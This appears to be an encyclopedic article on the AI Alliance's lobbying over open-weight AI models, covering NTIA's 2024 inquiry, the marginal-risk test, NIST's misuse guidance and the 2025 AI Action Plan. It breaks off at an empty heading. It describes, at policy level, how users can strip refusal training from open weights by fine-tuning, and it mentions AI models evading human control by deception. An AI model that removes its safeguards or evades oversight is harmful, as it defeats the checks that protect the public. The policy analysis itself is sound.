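# The AI Alliance's advocacy in US federal policy on open-weight models

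## The AI Alliance and the question of open model weights

The AI Alliance is a coalition of technology companies, universities and research organizations that promotes the open development of artificial intelligence. IBM and Meta launched it on December 5, 2023, five weeks after President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study AI models that anyone can download. The department was to report on the models' potential benefits and harms and recommend how the government should respond. The Alliance supported open models in that inquiry and still argues for them in Washington. Most of the argument concerns one part of an AI model, its weights.

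### What publishing the weights changes

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and together they determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable software and hardware can run the model without the training data or the developer's consent.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Users send requests through a website or programming interface, the model runs on the developer's computers (or a partner's), and only the answer comes back. The developer can therefore log requests, block some of them, close an abuser's account or quickly change the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In its filings, the Alliance uses the term "open foundation model". A foundation model is one trained on broad data that others can adapt to many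 uses.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 position paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, lists five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. More people can access them. Users can modify them more freely. Users can also run them on their own machines, which matters to a hospital or bank that is not allowed to send its records to an outside company. The developer cannot withdraw a model after release, because other people keep copies and can share them. And because the developer no longer runs the model, it does not see what people do with it.

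Users who are free to modify a model can also remove its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests by adjusting the weights, and a user who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples the user chooses, until it stops refusing. The developer can't force a fix onto that copy. Nor can the developer cut off access after discovering a mistake, as a closed developer can. Closed models have a milder version of the problem because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and Kapoor and colleagues note that customers can weaken safeguards that way too. Cloud companies that host open models can still do some monitoring because they know which models they are running.

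Publishing a model's weights does not make it open source in the usual sense. The definition in Kapoor and colleagues requires neither the training data nor the code, and it allows licenses that restrict use. Meta, for example, advertised Llama 2 as open source, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use it, as ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* points out.

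The arguments for and against publishing weights rest on the same properties. With published weights, researchers can study a model's internal workings and rerun an experiment on the identical model years later, whereas closed developers regularly retire their models. Small firms can build products on a model that would have cost millions to train. Kapoor and colleagues accept these benefits with reservations. They note that some research needs the training data, which open developers often withhold, and that the economic gains were "largely undocumented" when they wrote.

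### The coalition and its interests

The AI Alliance's launch announcement named more than 50 founding members and collaborators. They included the chipmakers AMD, Intel and Cerebras, large technology firms such as Dell, Oracle and Sony, and AI start-ups such as Stability AI and Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing models. Universities such as Yale and the University of Tokyo joined, as did the Linux Foundation and the physics laboratory CERN. The list also included two US federal agencies, NASA and the National Science Foundation. Their launch statements were about scientific research and did not mention regulation, so their participation is weak evidence of the government's view of open weights. The AI Alliance (2025) counted more than 180 organizations when it incorporated as two non-profits, and its trade association now advertises more than 200.

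Most of the announced program was technical, covering benchmarks, safety tools, open models, software for AI chips, and training for students. For its policy work, the Alliance promised educational material for the public and policymakers on topics including "precision regulation for AI", a phrase the announcement did not define. The policy topics it named shortly afterward included "regulation on applications", which suggests rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the underlying models.

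Many members stood to gain from open models. Meta and Stability AI released them, Hugging Face distributed them, and companies that sell chips or servers presumably benefit when customers run models on their own equipment. *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes Chris Padilla, the head of IBM's government affairs team, describing warnings about open-source AI as "a classic regulatory capture approach", meaning an attempt by leading firms to get rules that protect their position. That fall, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". Both men spoke for themselves or their employers, and the Alliance's own announcement was much milder.

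Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*, raised the same suspicion about the founders, asking whether the effort would further benefit incumbents. The article noted that researchers had called Meta's open-source claim for Llama 2 "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". The Alliance also had no agreed definition of "open". Sriram Raghavan, a vice president at IBM Research, told Lazzaro that a working group would develop a view, and that there are degrees of openness. The lack of a definition was awkward for a body about to advise governments, since any rule or exemption for "open" models has to specify which models it covers.

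Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic did not join the AI Alliance. All but Amazon had joined a rival industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. In *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023), Darío Gil, the head of IBM's research division, complained that the public conversation about AI had centered on "a very small number of institutions". When asked which ones, he said "You know who" and did not name them.

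Commercial rivalry explains only part of the split over open weights. Google had released open-weight models of its own by the time the Commerce Department opened its inquiry, and some of the sharpest critics of open release had no closed model to sell. O'Brien quotes one of them, David Evan Harris, comparing open publication of AI with sharing the secrets of the atomic bomb. Harris is a scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, whose computing college had joined the Alliance.

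In February 2024 the AI Alliance announced its first two working groups, one on safety tools and one on policy advocacy. The advocacy group was to bring engineers and policymakers together in public events, publish members' opinions on policy, and represent "the broader AI ecosystem reliant on open source" before policymakers. The AI Alliance's *AI Policy Advocacy Working Group* page lists three published works:

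- a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that ran the inquiry into open weights;
- a comment on draft guidance about the misuse of AI models from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce agency;
- a statement against SB 1047, a California bill that, in the AI Alliance's view, placed undue burdens on open-source development.

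The page also lists work in progress, including a survey for the Australian government and a submission for the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. A blog post offering a practical definition of open AI models is also unfinished, so the question put to Raghavan at the launch was apparently still unanswered a year later.

### Why the Commerce Department asked

The federal inquiry began with a passage in President Biden's order on AI. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until late July 2024, to consult the public and report to the president on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. It cited "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and gave the removal of a model's safeguards as an example of a risk.

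The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally without human labeling, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws, and evading human control by deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards. The clause on easy modification affects open models more, because anyone can modify them.

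This passage called for views on the risks of fine-tuning and safeguard removal, on the benefits for innovation and research, including safety research, and on voluntary, regulatory and international ways of managing these risks and benefits. It imposed no restrictions, but a separate section required companies developing dual-use foundation models to tell the government about their safety tests and how they protected their weights. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, that requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

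The two sections together worried supporters of open models. In early 2024 Axios reported fears that the order was a first step toward curbs that could shut out smaller companies and academics, while government officials feared that open models would reach "bad actors". Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". The inquiry into open weights had ended by January 20, 2025, when a new executive order rescinded the earlier one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

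NTIA published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on February 26, 2024, and gave the public 30 days to respond. It posed nine questions, most with several parts. NTIA first asked how to define "open" and "widely available", including whether a model qualifies once 10,000 organizations have it, once a million do, or only when anyone can download it. It also asked for an estimate of how long open models take to match the performance of closed ones. This interval matters because restricting open weights achieves little if equivalent weights will be public within months, and because it determines how much warning defenders get.

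NTIA also asked which tests could reveal the risks of releasing a particular model, whether safeguards could survive the release of weights, and whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation, at what cost and how reliably. It asked whether the government should support or restrict the availability of weights, whether sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub should host models that fail certain safety standards, and whether the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold would remain a useful measure of risk. It invited comparisons with the history of open-source software as well, which suited a coalition that included Red Hat and the Linux Foundation.

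### Marginal risk

NTIA also asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models, other software and other sources of information. The added risk is usually called marginal risk, meaning the risk that a technology poses beyond what existing technologies already pose. The idea became central to the inquiry, and NTIA's 2024 report found insufficient evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues gave the fullest account of how to assess it in a paper dated February 27, 2024, one day after the request for comment. Most of them worked at universities and non-profits, but the group included researchers at two Alliance members, Meta and Hugging Face.

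In a hypothetical case, people who attempt some harmful task succeed 10% of the time with existing tools, such as search engines, and 13% of the time with a newly released open-weight model. The marginal risk of the release is the difference, 3 percentage points. It depends on the baseline, so if a closed model already on the market gets people to 12%, the open model adds only 1 point. This comparison also leaves out how many people try. If 1,000 people attempt the task with the old tools, 100 succeed. If the open model then draws in 1,000 more and everyone uses it, 260 succeed, and most of the increase comes from the newcomers.

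The framework in Kapoor and colleagues has six steps, which they adapted from threat modeling in computer security:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, who would commit it, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that exist without them, both technical (spam filters) and legal (criminal penalties).
4. Set out the evidence that open models add risk beyond this, either by creating a new danger or by overwhelming existing defenses.
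5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk, including with new defenses that open models themselves make possible.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper examined two cases and reached opposite conclusions. It judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find and patch flaws first, and the paper reported no known evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. This judgment applied to the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defense.

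The paper found considerable marginal risk in sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but users could now fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person, after which even a novice could use it. Some of these models run on a phone. There were already documented victims. Because no one could recall the models already released, the paper discussed other remedies, such as action against the distribution of the images and of models built to make them.

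They also applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They say explicitly that the gaps do not make the studies wrong, but an incomplete study does not establish whether open models add risk. Whether the missing evidence counts for or against a restriction depends on who has the burden of proof, and the framework has no rule for assigning it.

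It also does not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for unforeseen dangers. They also set aside scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, although evading human oversight was one of the executive order's three examples. The baseline also moves with each release. In the invented example, if five successive releases each raise the success rate by 3 percentage points, each increase looks modest, but the rate goes from 10% to 25%. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison made at release cannot settle how much harm a model will do later, since users may strip its protections by fine-tuning. It also reports that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models.

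## The 2024 Commerce Department inquiry

NTIA took comments until March 27, 2024, and the AI Alliance sent one. The AI Alliance's *Responding to the U.S. NTIA request for comment* announces it without giving the text or any of the arguments. A one-sentence summary appears in the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a roundup by the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. According to the summary, the Alliance wanted three things:

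- regulation based on independent, evidence-based research into reliable ways of assessing marginal risk;
- effective risk management frameworks for developing open models responsibly;
- regulation that takes account of the benefits of open models, namely wider access to the technology and economic growth.

These requests are cautious. As summarized, they do not include ruling out restrictions on weights. Some other commenters went further. BSA, a software trade association, told NTIA to avoid restricting open models, and the data company Databricks wanted open weights allowed even for the most advanced models. The Alliance, whose members ranged from chipmakers to universities, may have struggled to agree on a position that firm.

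The Open Source Initiative counted 362 comments. NTIA's final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), gives 332, and neither source explains the difference. The Initiative described 31 of the comments, and its selection leans toward openness. It had filed a comment and joined a letter in favor of open models.

At least five founding members of the Alliance also filed separate comments: IBM, Meta, Intel, Stability AI and Hugging Face. IBM concentrated on benefits, arguing that open models lower the cost of entering the market and that outsiders cannot properly evaluate a model's safety without deep access to it, including its weights. Meta's comment was closer to the Alliance's first request. Meta asked for common scientific standards for assessing risk and a marginal-risk analysis that compared open models with both older technologies and closed models.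 Both companies also appealed to the national interest, IBM by citing competitiveness and Meta by arguing that the country gains when American open models are widely available. The one-sentence summary of the Alliance's comment does not mention the national interest, but the full comment may.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, took a different view. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) mainly recommended that the government get better at monitoring and forecasting when highly capable AI might arrive, and that it keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. NTIA recommended something close to the first and declined, for the moment, to recommend the second.

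Commenters also disagreed about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half. Stability AI counted roughly 28 months between OpenAI's GPT-2 and a comparable open model, but only about eight between GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. Meta thought no general estimate was possible. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024) suggested that growing costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag.

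### NTIA's recommendation

NTIA published its report in July 2024. It considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or actively promoting openness. It chose monitoring, mainly because it found too little evidence to determine whether restrictions were warranted.

NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet did. It said future models might, especially if developers trained them on specialized data. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear and the marginal risk of foreign military use unknown.

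Abusive imagery was the clear exception. NTIA found that open models had increased the marginal risk of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and of intimate images made without the subject's consent, because people could produce them cheaply and in volumes that overwhelm platforms and the police. But a restriction on dual-use foundation models would not have covered the models people used to make this material. One of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters, far below the "tens of billions" in the executive order's definition.

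NTIA had other reasons not to restrict weights. A ban would stop much of the research that could show how large the risks are. Developers in other countries could release similar models anyway, and investment and talent might move abroad. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. But NTIA rejected a hands-off policy too, which would have left the government less able to understand new risks or prepare for them. It suggested that the government could subsidize open models while monitoring them.

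The monitoring would be a cycle of collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it. To collect evidence, the government would encourage audits and disclosures and, where appropriate, compel them. This would include closed models, because a capability that appears in a leading closed model is likely to reach open ones within months or years. For each risk, officials would choose indicators, set a threshold for each indicator and list possible responses in advance.

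They would then compare the evidence with the thresholds. NTIA wanted them to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's appearance in closed models and its appearance in open ones, because a restriction works best before any open model has the capability. It also wanted better measures than model size. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 had already beaten the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks, although only Llama 2 was big enough to meet the executive order's definition.

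If a risk crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, the government could ban a model outright, limit the public to a hosted version, require a license before release, or bar hosting sites from carrying the weights. It could also leave the weights unrestricted and intervene elsewhere, for instance by controlling dangerous materials or improving phishing email filters.

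An appendix illustrates the process with a grid that classifies a weapon by how much training a person needs to build it with a model's help, from a specialized doctorate to none, and by how hard the materials are to buy. If the builder needs a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the suggested response is to do nothing. If someone with a master's degree could build the weapon with unregulated materials from a specialty supplier, officials should consider restricting either certain models or the materials. If an average adult could build it, restricting models is an option even when the materials are heavily regulated. NTIA offered the grid as an example of the method and did not propose these thresholds for actual use.

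Much of the monitoring that was supposed to accompany the open release of weights did not yet exist. NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. Its report was only advice to the president, and developers could go on releasing weights whether or not anyone built the monitoring.

### "At this time"

NTIA's central recommendation was that the government should let developers continue publishing the weights of dual-use foundation models "at this time", a phrase that limits the recommendation to the models and evidence of mid-2024. NTIA found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It also advised the government to keep the option of restricting certain classes of weights later. Using that option would require "significant evidence of risk", but NTIA did not define how much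 evidence that meant, so it was unclear how long developers of open models would remain free of restrictions.

The AI Alliance issued a statement welcoming the report, which it twice called "forward-thinking". It accurately quoted the "at this time" sentence and the one after it, on monitoring, but not the next sentence, about preserving the option to restrict.

Most of the statement is about the benefits of open models. The Alliance praised NTIA for recognizing what they do for science, entrepreneurs and small businesses, and listed examples that include IBM's Granite and Meta's Llama. It also cited a similar statement that it attributed to the Federal Trade Commission, though staff in the commission's technology office wrote it. The Alliance did not mention the finding on abusive imagery, the possibility of compulsory audits, or NTIA's doubts about competition. NTIA expected open weights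 to help companies that build products on existing models, but thought they were unlikely to affect competition much among the firms that train the most advanced ones, where computing power is the main constraint.

Selective praise is normal in such statements. In *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*, Mozilla also welcomed the decision not to restrict open models for now. The AI Alliance later quoted the report's list of benefits in its comments to NIST.

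There is little sign that the Alliance's own comment shaped the report. None of the 286 endnotes cites it, although they cite a different group, the Alliance for Trust in AI. IBM's comment appears in four notes and Meta's in two. The omission proves little by itself, since many notes only give examples and NTIA's staff may have read the comment without citing it.

More importantly, so many others asked for the same thing that it is hard to credit the Alliance with influencing NTIA. In a single endnote, NTIA quotes 17 comments that support or use the idea of marginal risk. They came from Meta, the US Chamber of Commerce, academic researchers, digital rights groups and Microsoft, which had not joined the Alliance. The report also repeatedly cites the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. NTIA would probably have adopted the test even if the Alliance had filed nothing. Several Alliance members did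 get their arguments into the report, but through their own comments.

### Problems with marginal risk as a test

The marginal-risk test had wide support, but its result can depend on which of its baselines matters most. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technologies and from models outside the order's definition. For a proposed restriction on weights, the risk also had to exceed that of open models already in circulation.

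In the earlier hypothetical case, an open model raised the success rate to 13%, only 1 percentage point above the 12% people already reached with a closed model. But if the closed model's developer could fix that model and bring the rate without the open model back down to 10%, the open model would add 3 points, and nobody could withdraw it. An assessor also has to decide whether to test the open model with its safeguards in place, which would be unrealistic for many models. Researchers had removed the safeguards from one version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

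Supporters of the test can reply that any assessment needs a baseline, and that without one a regulator would blame open models for things people can already do with a search engine. NTIA used the test to avoid rules that treat open models more strictly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. The test does not always clear open models, as the finding on abusive imagery shows. OpenAI and NTIA also interpreted the same case differently. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models, and that it could not have done so had it released the weights. NTIA noted that the hackers had chosen closed models, which suggests that attackers may use them even when open ones are available.

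Measuring each release against the previous ones creates a second difficulty, since small steps can add up to a large one. The practical defense of this approach is that banning a model does little good when people already have copies of something equivalent, though NTIA added that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another. That defense is a good argument against banning the fifth model in a series, but it also means that a restriction has to come before the first dangerous release, when the evidence is weakest. Fixed thresholds would help, because a run of small improvements would eventually cross them. The grid in NTIA's appendix, for example, is based on who could build a weapon with a model's help, regardless of what earlier models could do.

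A threshold is useful only if someone measures whether models cross it, and in 2024 few people did. Researchers mostly studied models that developers had already released. NTIA conceded that this work offered little insight into future models, and that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the weights were public. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that none of the small studies so far had measured how much a model trained on purpose on, say, virology papers would help someone develop a biological weapon. Without such tests, a lack of evidence of harm is only weak evidence of safety. The Center also cited Evo, a DNA model that someone had fine-tuned, less than a month after its release, on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Other people may therefore be able to restore a dangerous capability that a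 developer chose to leave out.

The replies mostly concern the burden of proof. GitHub argued that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions, and the International Center for Law & Economics wanted solid evidence before any intervention. If the possibility of harm were enough to justify restrictions, a regulator could block almost any new technology. Restrictions also do harm that is hard to see, such as preventing safety research. EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases open models, warned that they would have significant drawbacks and comparatively little benefit.

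The Johns Hopkins center took a position between these two. It endorsed the marginal-risk test and did not ask for export controls on open models in 2024, but it wanted the government to prepare such controls in case a dangerous model appeared. This seems more defensible where the possible harm is very large, because a government can lift a restriction later but nobody can recall released weights. The case for waiting is much stronger for smaller harms that society can adapt to.

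NTIA hoped to avoid the dilemma by using closed models as an early warning. For this to work, the government would have to test those models, recognize the danger and agree on a response before open models caught up. Most estimates that commenters gave NTIA put the lag between closed and open models in early 2024 at six months to a year and a half.

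## NIST's misuse guidance and the 2025 AI Action Plan

NTIA's plan to monitor dangerous capabilities depended on somebody testing for them. In July 2024, the month of NTIA's report, NIST, another Commerce Department agency, published draft advice on how developers should do that testing and act on the results. NIST's AI Safety Institute, then a new unit, wrote the draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2024). It covers deliberate misuse, such as building weapons, attacking computer systems or making sexual images of children, but not accidents. Its practices are suggestions that NIST cannot enforce.

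The draft's seven objectives cover a model from planning to use. A developer would list the people who might misuse the model and what they might do with it, then decide how much of each risk to accept. It would guard the model against theft, test its capabilities, and hire outsiders to try to get past its safeguards. Under Objective 5, which matters most for open models, a developer should widen access to a model, including by releasing its weights, only after adequately managing the risk of misuse. The last two objectives cover responding to misuse after release and making disclosures to the public.

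### The Alliance's objections

The AI Alliance replied in September 2024, in a comment that it said did not reflect the views of any particular member. One complaint was that NIST had concentrated on "initial developers", the companies that train a model, and neglected everyone who handles the model afterward. The AI Alliance described the steps a business takes to build a product on somebody else's model: defining the task, picking a model, collecting data, adapting the model, adding safeguards, assessing the risks and monitoring the result. Each step can add or reduce risks. The risk of a given ability also depends on the product. Summarizing a restaurant's lunch options carries little risk, for example, while summarizing threats from a terrorist organization carries more.

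The Alliance wanted NIST either to cover all these parties or to limit the guidance to risks that developers are uniquely placed to reduce. Otherwise, it argued, developers would have to "micromanage" what other businesses do with their models.

The Alliance also accused NIST of relying on safeguards and measurements that do not exist yet. The draft lists unsolved problems. For instance, a model's results on one task may reveal little about its results on another, and few techniques can show whether safeguards hold up in real use. The Alliance thought NIST had recommended practices as if these problems were solved, and it asked for a research program instead. SIIA, a software trade association, suggested the milder remedy of labeling practices "aspirational" where technical guidance is lacking. But NIST's advice was more usable than the Alliance's complaint suggests. NIST told developers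 to get reliable evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, and a developer who cannot get that evidence can still follow the advice by not relying on the safeguard.

The complaint about marginal risk was weaker. The Alliance wanted NIST to adopt NTIA's standard, citing support from the rival Frontier Model Forum. But NIST had already advised developers to estimate how much a model would help an attacker compared with other available models and digital tools. That amounts to a marginal-risk comparison, and a note to the passage cites Kapoor and colleagues. NIST had also told developers to weigh benefits when setting their limits on risk. The Alliance overlooked both passages. It also wrote that the draft "mandates" safeguards, although NIST had described its practices as suggestions that might not suit every case.

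### Models that nobody can withdraw

The Alliance objected mainly to Objectives 5 and 6, which it read as recommending that developers be able to withdraw access to a model, monitor its use and moderate its behavior after release. The developer of an open model cannot do any of this once other people have copies. The Alliance called the recommendations "inconsistent with the very nature of open foundation models" and argued that much of these models' value comes from the absence of central control.

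NIST's draft guidance recommends monitoring for misuse only "where possible". When weights are widely available, it suggests that developers look for other ways to detect patterns of malicious use and use what they learn from incidents in decisions about later models. Open developers face a heavier burden before release. NIST warned that publishing weights significantly limits a developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse, and told developers to take this into account when deciding how to deploy a model.

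Critics of open release go further and argue that the inability to withdraw a model is the danger itself, so it cannot excuse open developers from a safety practice. An open developer has to get the release decision right the first time, which seems a good reason to demand more evidence beforehand. The Center for AI Policy had already urged NTIA to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

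Shifting more of the work to deployers helps only if they want to prevent harm. A bank that builds a chatbot on an open model has good reasons to add filters and watch for abuse, but a criminal who downloads the same model is his own deployer and won't add safeguards. The Alliance partly avoided this problem by using "misuse" more broadly than NIST did, to include accidents by deployers who lack knowledge or experience, which NIST had expressly excluded. The lunch menu example has the same weakness, since it shows that risk varies among legitimate products and does not involve an attacker.

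In its comment, the Alliance said developers should still test their models for misuse and fine-tune them for safety before release, then give deployers user guides and safety tools. It argued that public access makes models safer over time because more people can look for vulnerabilities, including ones that closed models share. Under its marginal-risk standard, the risk from malicious users counts only to the extent that the model gives them something they could not get elsewhere.

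Some of these points are weaker than others. Outside researchers can find a flaw and the developer can fix it in the next version, but copies of the old version will still have it. Users can also undo safety fine-tuning, as researchers had already done with Llama 2. NIST's draft lists two measures better suited to open weights: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and training a model so that its safeguards are harder to remove through later fine-tuning. The Alliance mentioned neither, although both would have helped its case.

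Marginal risk is the strongest part of the reply, but it has to be measured, and the Alliance asked NIST to judge models by it while complaining that methods for measuring misuse were missing. The Alliance could fairly answer that this is why NIST should develop them. In the meantime, somebody has to decide whether to release each model, and the Alliance did not name a level of risk at which a developer should keep the weights private. Its argument is convincing for a model that adds little to what attackers already have, but for one that adds a lot, the only protection it offers against malicious users is safeguards they can remove.

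### The second draft

NIST published a revision of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on January 15, 2025. The revision keeps the seven objectives with new wording. The Alliance had proposed changes to each objective, and the table compares its proposals with the revision.

| Objective | AI Alliance's proposal | NIST's second draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anticipate misuse | NIST should identify the risks that developers should focus on | New appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks |
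| 2. Plan for it | Flexible, collaborative plans; developers handle the risks they are best equipped to reduce | Developers match safeguards to expected capabilities and consider the costs and benefits |
| 3. Prevent theft | Confidentiality should matter only for proprietary models with a significant risk of theft | The title now ends with "if necessary" |
| 4. Measure the risk | NIST should supply a framework for measurement | New appendix on types of test, grading and what the results can show |
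| 5. Manage risk before release | Testing and fine-tuning before release; guides and safety tools for deployers | Advice to consider offering a hosted version before releasing weights |
| 6. Respond to misuse | Feedback channels, rewards for finding flaws, a commitment to fix problems | Feedback channels for open models; cooperation with hosting sites; rewards kept from the first draft |
| 7. Be transparent | No single required method | Regular public reports, with more discretion over sharing sensitive details |

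The revision met two of the Alliance's main objections fairly directly. NIST stated that the guidance applies to the added risk a model introduces, "i.e., the marginal risk", and told developers to measure it against the tools attackers already have. It also added a section on the rest of the supply chain. For example, hosting sites can write terms of service that reduce misuse and can look for evidence of violations, while deployers can use information from the original developer to manage the risks of their own products. But NIST still focused mainly on initial developers, who know the most about how a model works and control its first release.

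NIST also softened some advice without making an explicit exception for open models. The first draft advised developers to set a risk threshold for each threat and to consider modifying, delaying or canceling a deployment if the risk was too high. The main text of the second draft refers more loosely to an organization's "risk tolerances", and NIST removed the option to cancel. NIST kept the warning that nobody can easily recall published weights. Offering a hosted version before releasing the weights addresses the critics' concern better than the Alliance's own proposals did, because the developer can watch how people use the model while still able to withdraw it.

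The AI Alliance says that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations", and the revised guidance does overlap with them. NIST's announcement of the revision, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists marginal risk, open models and the supply chain among the main changes, and credits feedback from more than 70 experts. The Center for AI Policy, which is much more worried about open weights than the Alliance, also supported some of the changes. Its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised the expanded guidance for the rest of the supply chain. It also welcomed changes that matched the group's own earlier advice, such as more detail on timelines, so the Alliance was not alone in seeing its requests in the text.

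NIST does not seem to have issued a final version of its misuse guidance. Five days after it published the second draft, President Donald Trump revoked the executive order that the guidance was partly based on. NIST still took comments until March 15, 2025, and *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), in a March 2026 update, described the project as active as of August 2025. Later documents in the series have narrower subjects. For example, AI 800-2 gives advice on automated benchmark tests, and NIST said it expected to cover other kinds of evaluation later.

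In November 2026 the agency requested comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses. Uplift is the extra help a person gets from an AI system, which is close to what a marginal-risk assessment has to measure. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the remaining tasks.

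### Advice for a new administration

Comments on the Trump administration's planned AI strategy were also due on March 15, 2025. The National Science Foundation had requested them on behalf of the White House science office (OSTP). The Alliance filed a day early. It summarized its message in four points: open AI is good for the economy, the government should use it, researchers should have a permanent national AI resource, and the government should not put export controls on open models.

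The AI Alliance (2025) called it "premature" to define open-source AI formally. In the comment, it used "open" to mean that a model's weights are publicly available under a permissive license that allows research and commercial use. This definition is close to the usual meaning of "open-weight" and does not require developers to release training data or code. It also leaves "permissive" undefined, so it is unclear whether a model like Llama 2, whose license limits use by the largest companies, counts as open.

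The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan lists recommendations, mostly to federal agencies, and includes a passage on encouraging open-source and open-weight models.

#### Economic benefit

The Alliance argued that AI's economic benefits will be greatest if open models are widely available. It cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, and a McKinsey estimate of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion in global economic gains. As the comment's footnotes show, both figures are for generative AI in general and do not separate open models from closed ones. The comment to NIST cited a possible $10 trillion increase in global output from AI, a figure that also does not separate the two.

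The Alliance wanted the government to count only the risk that open models add to existing risks. By the same standard, their benefit is what they add to an economy that already has closed models, and none of these estimates measures that. The Alliance's other arguments are more relevant. Small firms can adapt an open model for much less than it costs to train a new one, and free models probably put pressure on closed developers to lower their prices. The comment does not estimate either effect.

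The White House largely accepted the general case for open models. The Action Plan supports them because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, organizations can keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics need access to weights. It lets developers decide whether to release their models openly and calls for the government to create favorable conditions for open models. It also directs NTIA to bring companies and others together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use them.

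#### Government use

In its second request, the Alliance asked the administration to tell agencies "not to prefer proprietary models over open source", which would be neutral between the two. In the same sentence, it asked for procurement rules that "prioritize open models" whenever feasible, which would instead favor its members' products. It also wanted agencies to work with companies to test AI for national security risks, and to keep enough experts to do so.

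The government did less on procurement than the Alliance asked. The Action Plan promotes AI throughout the federal government and proposes a shared purchasing system that would let agencies choose among several models. This system is compatible with neutrality, but the plan does not give open models priority. The plan came closer to the Alliance's position on testing, calling for government evaluations of the most advanced models for national security risks.

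#### A permanent research resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers access to computing power, data and models that few universities can afford. The Alliance asked the White House to work with Congress on the CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan bill that would make NAIRR permanent. This is the least contentious of the four requests. A permanent NAIRR would help academics study open models, though they could also use it for other work.

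The Alliance got support for the resource in the Action Plan, which backs the pilot and recommends building a lean, lasting organization to run it. The plan does not ask Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would have secured the resource in law. House members reintroduced the bill in late March 2025, after the Alliance had filed its comment, but Congress had not passed it by the end of the year.

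#### Export controls

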